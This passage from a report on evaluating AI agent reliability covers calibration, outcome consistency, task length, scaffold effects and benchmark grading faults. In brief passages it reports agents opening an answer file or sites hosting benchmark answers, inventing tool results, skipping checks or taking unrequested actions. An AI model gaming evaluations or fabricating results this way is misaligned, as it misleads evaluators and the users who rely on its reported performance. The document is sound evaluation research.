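An unreliable agent is easier to use if its confidence shows which results need checking. After each run, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then measured calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. They sorted the runs into groups by confidence and calculated

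calibration = 1 − Σ (share of runs in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|.

Suppose an agent is 90% confident in each of ten runs and passes six, and 50% confident in each of another ten and passes five. Its calibration is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.85.

An agent that passes 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

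Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, choosing an agent's most confident runs mostly worked no better than choosing at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The revised study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers ran the models at temperature zero, the setting that makes their word choices least random. They acknowledge that this may overstate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher temperature.

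The overall index is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. For predictability, it uses 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence. The index rose much more slowly than accuracy, partly because robustness, which makes up a third of it, has almost no room to improve. Even the least accurate agent on the tracker has an overall robustness of 0.92.

The index isn't fully separate from accuracy either. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its predictability score equals its success rate. The index is 0.18 higher for the top-ranked agent than for the bottom-ranked one, and predictability accounts for about three quarters of that gap. Outcome consistency is better evidence that reliability lags behind, because it directly shows that agents often fail tasks they can solve. In the same study, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

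In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker had no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it couldn't show whether the trend had continued.

### Two objections to measuring reliability

The minimum possible outcome consistency rises with accuracy, which partly supports the objection that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. An agent that passes 80% of its runs can have a consistency of 0.36 or higher, depending on how its failures are spread over tasks. The minimum is 0.64 for an agent that passes 90% of its runs and 0.96 for one that passes 99%.

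Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two equally accurate agents can fail very differently. In *New Paper*, the team's own account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. They doubt that language model agents are on track for this but admit they could be wrong. A straight-line projection of their index would reach 100% in three years, but they expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last.

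This reply is convincing for current agents, but less convincing for outcome consistency as accuracy approaches 100%. The severity of failures is a separate matter, since an agent that fails once in a thousand runs may still do something disastrous in that run.

The other objection is that variety can be good. A brainstorming tool that always produces the same ideas is of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may get around obstacles that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest users leave out or reweight the scores that conflict with their goals. They also suggest agents could explore different strategies during development and follow a consistent plan once in use.

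The objection is strong when applied to the route an agent takes but weak when applied to the outcome, because two customers with identical refund requests should get the same answer however the agent arrives at it. Changing the weights changes the overall index, so a single ranking can't suit every use.

### Longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how performance changes with task length. They built 396 tasks in three areas and gave them to ten open-weight models. With three runs per task on each of two scaffolds, they completed 23,392 runs. The table gives the results for the simpler scaffold. Partial credit is the weighted share of subtasks that the agent completed.

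| Time a person needs | Runs passed | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Task length had a large effect on software tasks and almost none on document tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Model rankings also changed with length. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, and fourth on the longest, with 66.7%.

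Khanal and colleagues define a "reliability decay curve" using pass^k, but they plot pass@1. Their results show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not whether the agents become less consistent.

They also report that the variance of results more than doubled on longer tasks for the four best models and fell for the weakest ones, and they describe high variance as a sign of capability. The success rates alone explain most of this pattern, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, and is highest when *p* is 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.2, compared with the reported 2.5.

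### Collapse or exploration?

Long runs sometimes end in what Khanal and colleagues call a meltdown, in which the agent loops, contradicts itself or invents tool results. They try to detect this from the variety of tools in a sliding window of five calls. Their measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of calls in the window that use tool *i*. They record a meltdown when *H* exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

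| Five calls in a row | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Run, run, run, run, run | 0 | No |
| Read, read, write, write, run | 1.52 | No |
| List, read, search, write, write | 1.92 | Yes |
| List, read, search, write, run | 2.32 | Yes |

With five calls, an agent crosses the threshold when it uses at least four different tools. An agent stuck on one tool has an entropy of zero, so the measure misses a typical meltdown. A separate check in the researchers' software stopped runs that repeated an identical call three times within six steps. The measure could also flag an agent that is working sensibly, such as one that lists a folder, reads a file, looks something up, edits the code and runs the tests.

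On the longest tasks, the measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but no more than 4% for any other model. These two models also earned the most partial credit. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range of tools. The researchers also set the threshold for flagging a run using 1,590 runs on short tasks, which may require less variety.

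To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator could compare flagged and unflagged runs by the same model on the same task. If flagged runs fail more often and make little progress after the flag, the variety probably indicates a meltdown. If they succeed just as often, the agent is probably exploring. Until someone makes this comparison, high tool variety alone isn't good evidence of a meltdown.

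### Faults that repetition can't reveal

Repeating a run doesn't help if the grader is wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set, some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. The highest accuracy on that page is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on the page for all 50 tasks.

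A wrong answer key can also distort the reliability scores. An agent that confidently gives the right answer is scored as overconfident, and one that gives it in every run is scored as failing consistently. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent.

Correct answer keys can be uninformative too. *Veritas* (2026) examined τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution doesn't change the database. The grader can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing, so an idle agent would have a perfect pass^k on these tasks.

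The Princeton researchers found that their GAIA agent could open a file containing the correct answers, and that it often went straight to websites that hosted them. The setup also had faults that hurt the agent's performance, including a missing software component that made it fail every task with an Excel file.

Usage limits can keep the hardest runs out of the results. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free plans hit their daily quotas after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%.

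### How many runs and how many tasks?

An agent with a 55% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so five straight successes are weak evidence of reliability. Ruling out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out one below 99.9% takes about 3,000. Most benchmarks can't repeat each task that often, so they can't confirm the levels of accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues consider necessary for high-stakes work.

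Too few runs can also change a ranking. With the weaker model in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the coding agent Codex solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in three passes. A database agent scored between 66% and 71%, so either agent could have ranked higher in a comparison based on one pass.

More runs don't replace more tasks, however. Suppose an evaluator runs *M* tasks *N* times each and wants to know how the agent would do on similar tasks in general. The variance of the average success rate is

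*B*/*M* + *W*/(*N* × *M*),

where *B* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *W* is the average variance of a single run's result within a task. Extra runs reduce only the second term. If the evaluator cares only about these particular tasks, the first term doesn't matter.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* reports a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks gave a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points, when the correct interval was about ±14 points.

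Tasks can also be related. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) contains 201 tasks built from 47 templates. An agent that misunderstands one template may fail all the tasks built from it, so the paper uses templates as the independent units when calculating uncertainty.

### When an average hides a disaster

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall index because averaging it with other scores could hide a rare catastrophe. They used GPT-4o to look for violations, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, and calculated

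safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. This score can also hide catastrophic failures, because two agents can score the same even though few companies would consider them equally safe. An agent that destroys a customer's records in 2% of tasks scores 0.98 (1 − 0.02 × 1), and so does an agent that commits a low-level violation in 8% of tasks (1 − 0.08 × 0.25).

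Harmful side effects in runs that pass need their own score too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* marks them separately, for example when an agent moves a meeting as asked but also sends unrequested invitations to people outside the company.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. A company could decide, for example, that one destroyed record disqualifies an agent, however well it does on everything else.

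## Comparing agents across scaffolds

An evaluation measures the model and the scaffold together, so one agent may score higher than another because of its model, its scaffold or how well the two work together. An evaluator who changes both at once can't tell which of these caused the difference.

### What the scaffold does to each measure

The scaffold builds the context, executes the actions and controls when the run ends, so switching scaffolds can change all four measures even when the model stays the same.

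Suppose the same model works for the airline under two scaffolds. The plain one only passes text back and forth. The assisted one also repeats the customer's 200-dollar limit before every payment, corrects the format of times such as "6:30 PM", adds the latest fares to the context and retries failed calls.

| Measure | Plain scaffold | Assisted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Goal coherence | The agent may lose track of the limit | The limit is always in the latest context |
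| Action validity | Every malformed call counts | The log may show only the corrected calls |
| State accuracy | The agent may rely on an old fare | The agent can copy the current fare |
| Steps to first failure | The first malformed call ends the count | The scaffold fixes the call and the count continues |

The second agent will probably score better on all four measures, and the airline would be right to prefer it, but those scores reflect the scaffold as well as the model. A scaffold can also lower the scores, for example if its summaries omit the limit.

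Stopping rules also affect comparisons between scaffolds. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) found that, on medical tasks, scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer than in its scores on the questions answered in common.

### Five commands in one step

Scaffolds also differ in how much work fits into a step. Suppose a coding agent runs 20 commands, and the twelfth deletes a file that the project needs. One scaffold accepts one command per step, and another accepts five.

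| | One command per step | Five commands per step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the run | 20 | 4 |
| Step at which the first failure occurs | 12 | 3 |
| Command at which the first failure occurs | 12 | 12 |
| Steps without an error | 95% | 75% |

The agent did the same work in both cases, but it seems to fail after a quarter as many steps under the second scaffold. If every command has a 1% chance of causing the failure, the hazard is also higher under the second scaffold, at 4.9% per step compared with 1% under the first. Half of all runs fail within 69 steps under the first scaffold and within 14 under the second, which is about 70 commands in both cases.

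Agents do combine commands like this. In a run described by Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to create a shared folder, and one step chained four commands to create a temporary folder, create a group and add two users. The shell (the program that executes typed commands) stops such a chain when a command fails. It created the folder but failed to create the group, so it never ran the commands to add the users. An evaluator could count this as one failed step, one success in two attempted commands or one success in four requested commands.

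Counting commands instead of steps makes the two scaffolds easier to compare, but it doesn't remove every difference. An agent that sends five commands at once sees the results only at the end. If the second command fails, the last three may build on the error before the agent can react.

### Other units

Evaluators can measure the length of a run in several other units.

| Unit | What it measures | How it can mislead |
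|---|---|---|
| Required actions | The fewest actions that complete the task | It describes the task, not what the agent did |
| State changes | Actions that change something outside the agent | It leaves out reading and reasoning |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | A scaffold that resends a long history uses more for the same work |
| Time | Minutes or hours elapsed | It depends on hardware and server load |
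| Cost | The price of the run | Prices differ between models and change over time |

The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", for example, took 98 actions but made only two state changes. Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They also note that benchmarks test different kinds of length. Each decision in Vending-Bench is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, gives agents a fixed time limit of up to eight hours.

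Agents with similar success rates can differ widely in how many tokens they waste and how much they cost. In *MedicalHarness*, the open model Gemma 4 scored 0.10 out of 1 on clinical calculations with the OpenClaw scaffold and 0.09 with Codex, but it used about 520,000 tokens per run with OpenClaw and 60,000 with Codex. Prices can matter as much as the number of tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found that GPT-5 solved 30% of a set of scientific data tasks, while o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

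State changes are a good unit for comparing how much agents do before they cause damage, and cost is better for deciding which agent to buy. Pan and colleagues add that a failure count can be converted to a rate only if the evaluator also records exposure, the amount of work the system did, in units such as task-hours or tool calls. An agent with five failures may be more reliable than one with two if it did ten times as much work.

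### Every model under every scaffold

An evaluator can separate the effects of models and scaffolds by running every model under every scaffold on the same tasks, which is called a crossed design. Each combination needs several runs per task, because otherwise a lucky run can be mistaken for a good fit between model and scaffold.

In October 2026, Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and resolving insurance denials in a browser. Within each comparison, they used the same model version, serving software, context window and one-hour time limit. They left each scaffold's own prompts, tool formats, retries and stopping rules in place because these are part of the scaffold.

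Agents given equal time can still use different amounts of other resources. On the browser tasks, Gemma 4 used 12.0 million tokens per run under OpenClaw and 4.0 million under another scaffold, Hermes, so a token limit could have changed the comparison. Evaluators should set the limit that will apply in actual use and also report the other resources used.

The researchers split each average score into five parts:

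score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run deviation.

The main effects are the model effect, which is a model's average score over all scaffolds minus the overall average, and the scaffold effect, which is a scaffold's average score over all models minus the overall average. The interaction is a model-scaffold pair's average minus the sum of the overall average and the two main effects. The run deviation is the score of one run minus the average for its pair.

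The scaffold effect and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. No scaffold was best for every model and task. The difference between scaffolds was sometimes large. For example, Gemma 4 correctly answered 49% of the questions about patient histories under a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 77% under Codex.

### Seven models under three scaffolds

Zhao and colleagues' study of failed runs on Terminal-Bench also has a crossed design, with seven models and three scaffolds. MiniSWE is a lightweight scaffold, OpenHands is a platform with many tools, and Terminus2 operates a terminal directly. The table shows the share of tasks each model-scaffold pair passed, with averages added.

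| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Devstral 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Coder | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE | 34% | 35% | 36% | 27% | 33% | 29% | 19% | 30.4% |
| OpenHands | 45% | 35% | 31% | 35% | 31% | 31% | 30% | 34.0% |
| Terminus2 | 39% | 40% | 41% | 43% | 33% | 29% | 40% | 37.9% |
| Average | 39.3% | 36.7% | 36.0% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 34.1% |

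All of these models date from 2025, so the table is useful for explaining the method but not for choosing a model today.

GPT-5 ranks first under OpenHands, third under MiniSWE and fifth under Terminus2. The overall average pass rate is 34.1%. GPT-5's average is 5.2 points higher, and the average for Terminus2 is 3.8 points higher. If only these main effects mattered, GPT-5 would pass 34.1 + 5.2 + 3.8 = 43.1% of tasks under Terminus2. It passed 39%, so the interaction is −4.1 points. Under OpenHands, the main effects predict 39.2% and GPT-5 passed 45%, so the interaction is +5.8 points.

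A model may rank lower by chance. Each pass rate comes from at most 89 runs, one per task, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points. The top five models under Terminus2 are within 4 points of each other, a difference of fewer than four tasks. GPT-5 could easily have come first or second if the runs were repeated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are harder to attribute to chance, since the model passed 19% of tasks under MiniSWE and 40% under Terminus2. Qwen3 Coder's pass rate was nearly the same under all three scaffolds.

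Squaring the effects and summing them over the 21 pairs shows how much each part contributes. The models account for about a third of the variation in the table and the scaffolds for 27%. The remaining 40% comes from chance and from interaction between models and scaffolds. If all the tasks were equally difficult, chance alone would typically produce a remainder of about this size. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so chance probably explains less, but only repeated runs could show how much.

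The table has other limitations. About 71% of the runs came from earlier public data, and the researchers describe their comparison of systems as observational.

### How much depends on the scaffold?

Larger studies from 2026 found a much bigger role for the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 public results from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, submitted up to September 2026. Models appeared to account for 53% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 38% and particular pairings of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models had run under only one scaffold, so the data couldn't reliably separate the effects of model and scaffold. Among the 35 results in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where developers test the same models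 under many scaffolds, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

Each share depends on which models an evaluator compares, so these percentages conflict with the smaller table less than they seem to. Suppose an eighth model joined the table and failed every task under all three scaffolds. The models' share of the variation would rise from a third to 87%, and the scaffolds' share would fall from 27% to 4%, although changing the scaffold would matter just as much for the other seven models. Those seven were roughly comparable, whereas the results on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0.4% to 79.2% of tasks solved. A developer choosing among a few similar models should therefore expect the scaffold to matter more than Bulut's percentages suggest.

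Some individual pairs also differ a lot from the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result on SWE-bench Verified, 53%, with one company's scaffold. The older GPT-4o solved only 26% with that scaffold, but 38% to 39% with two others. Bulut points out that the share for pairs also includes chance and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of a scaffold or more attempts per task.

Evidence from other kinds of tasks is less favorable to the model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers nine benchmarks in coding, science, web navigation and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues built it partly because comparisons between scaffolds were rare. In earlier work, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their nine models under the same scaffold. They began with 21,730 runs of these models, at a cost of about $40,000.

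Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed a later version of the data, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Overall, they couldn't tell whether models or scaffolds contributed more to the scores. They also calculated inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how consistently scaffolds rank the models. It is 1 if two scaffolds agree perfectly and close to 0 if the ranking under one barely predicts the ranking under the other. Reliability was 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing research papers but only 0.15 for one on using websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.58.

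Agreement on websites is probably low because the two scaffolds show the model different things. One gives it a browser automation tool, and the other relies on screenshots. A model that is poor at reading images would do much worse with the second.

Testing more tasks doesn't solve this problem. Let *M* be the variance between models, *P* the variance due to particular pairs and *a* the number of scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of the model ranking approaches

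*M* / (*M* + *P*/*a*).

If *M* and *P* are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten. Each benchmark on the leaderboard had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the leaderboard's model rankings by at most 0.10. The same data rank complete agents with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, because that ranking doesn't require separating the model's effect from the scaffold's. A buyer choosing a model and scaffold together can therefore use it.

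A scaffold can also affect results on individual tasks without changing the average. Hardy and colleagues found an 84% probability that an agent's scaffold has more influence than its model on which tasks it solves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in safety tests, where the average effect of a scaffold was negligible. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large, but still small compared with the differences between benchmarks.

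Small studies that cross models with scaffolds can suggest interactions between the two that aren't there. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models under four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, once each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task under three of the scaffolds and by three tasks under the fourth. With 15 tasks and no repeats, chance could easily explain the larger gap. The fourth scaffold also includes worked examples in the prompt, and Kapoor and colleagues had excluded its airline version because the examples leaked benchmark data.

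Running every model in every scaffold is expensive, but evaluators can estimate some of the results. Bulut predicted the results of untested pairs by adding the estimated effects of the model and the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the predictions missed by 4.1 percentage points on average if both had appeared in other runs, and by 10.9 points if only one had. Bulut recommends running every new model in one fixed reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. Users should still test a model in the scaffold they will deploy, because an average error of four points, though small for a rough ranking, is as large as the difference between 95% and 99% reliability.

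### Do agents fail in the same way under different scaffolds?

Rahman and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends on the task and the feedback it gets, not on the scaffold. In TRAVERSE, they found that under each of four scaffolds, the agent often didn't notice its first mistake, carried on and didn't recover. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that scaffolds substantially affect success.

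Both can be right, because a scaffold can change how often an agent fails without changing the way it fails. In the crossed data, "epistemic" errors, in which the agent misuses information it already has, were the most common cause of failure for all 21 pairs. Averaged over the models, they caused 58% of failures under MiniSWE, 54% under OpenHands and 62% under Terminus2. The mix of causes can still differ between scaffolds. For Claude Sonnet 4, epistemic errors caused 57% of failures under OpenHands and 80% under Terminus2.

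TRAVERSE's conclusion is also stronger than its evidence supports. The software and computer-use runs came from existing collections, in which different scaffolds had worked on different tasks. If one scaffold ran mostly software repairs, where failing tests reveal mistakes, and another ran mostly terminal tasks with little feedback, a difference in recovery could come from either the scaffolds or the tasks. The data therefore can't rule out an effect of the scaffold. In addition, all three parts of the pattern occurred together in only 13.7% of the runs with a first mistake. Repeating the analysis on crossed runs, in which every scaffold attempts the same tasks, would be a much better test.

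### A memory scaffold that didn't help

Adding a feature to a scaffold can make an agent perform worse. Khanal and colleagues compared their simpler scaffold with one that let the agent write notes to itself and inserted all of them into the system prompt at every step. On tasks that take people more than 30 minutes, none of the ten models earned more partial credit with the notes. The researchers classify the effect as harmful for six models and neutral for four. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71.

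The line between "harmful" and "neutral" is inconsistent, because three models lost 0.03 but only two of them count as harmed. Still, all ten differences were zero or negative, so a general benefit is unlikely.

Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead. Writing a note takes a step, and notes take up context space. Their software also stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens. If an agent's notes came to 500 tokens and the scaffold inserted them 50 times, they would use 25,000 tokens, about a fifth of that budget. An agent that writes ten notes before a mistake also reaches it ten steps later, so it would appear to last longer before its first failure without having done more of the task.

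The result does not extend to every kind of memory. Both scaffolds kept the conversation in the context, so many notes probably repeated what the agent could already see. Notes may be more useful when a scaffold has to shorten the history. The agents also decided for themselves what to write down. Having software keep an exact record is a different approach, and in PushBench it helped agents that had to collect a fixed number of items.

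### When the scaffold crashes

Some failures come from neither the model's decisions nor the scaffold's design. In Who&When, for example, content-filter crashes ended 26 of the 58 runs from one multi-agent system and none of the 126 runs from the other. Wang, Wen and colleagues found the crashes with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on judgment. They recommend that evaluators report runs ended by the scaffold separately from agent errors.

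Such a run counts as a failure in the success rate of the complete system, because the user didn't get a proper result. For measures within the run, it is censored at the crash, and any answer that the experiment script printed afterwards shouldn't count as a false statement by the agent. The evaluator should separately study runs in which the filter reacted to something the agent wrote.

Faulty records can also distort an analysis of scaffolds. Bulut found two results on SWE-bench Verified whose task files contradicted their reported scores. In one, Gemini 3 Pro had reportedly solved 69.6% of the tasks, but the file marked every task as unsolved. Including these two results would have made the variance for particular pairs more than five times as large.

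Simply dropping crashed runs can reverse a comparison. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks under each of two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 70 |
| Failed | 20 | 30 |
| Crashed | 20 | 0 |
| Success rate, all runs | 60% | 70% |
| Success rate without crashed runs | 75% | 70% |

A user would be better off with scaffold B, but an evaluator who excludes the crashed runs would recommend A. If the crashes came from a temporary server fault, A's true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and the evaluator should repeat those runs.

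Khanal and colleagues recommend reporting the completion rate, the share of planned runs that end without an infrastructure error. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs, or 24%, ended abnormally or never finished. The researchers excluded these runs because they were studying the agents' behavior, which is reasonable, but someone choosing a scaffold would also need to know how many of them came from each scaffold.
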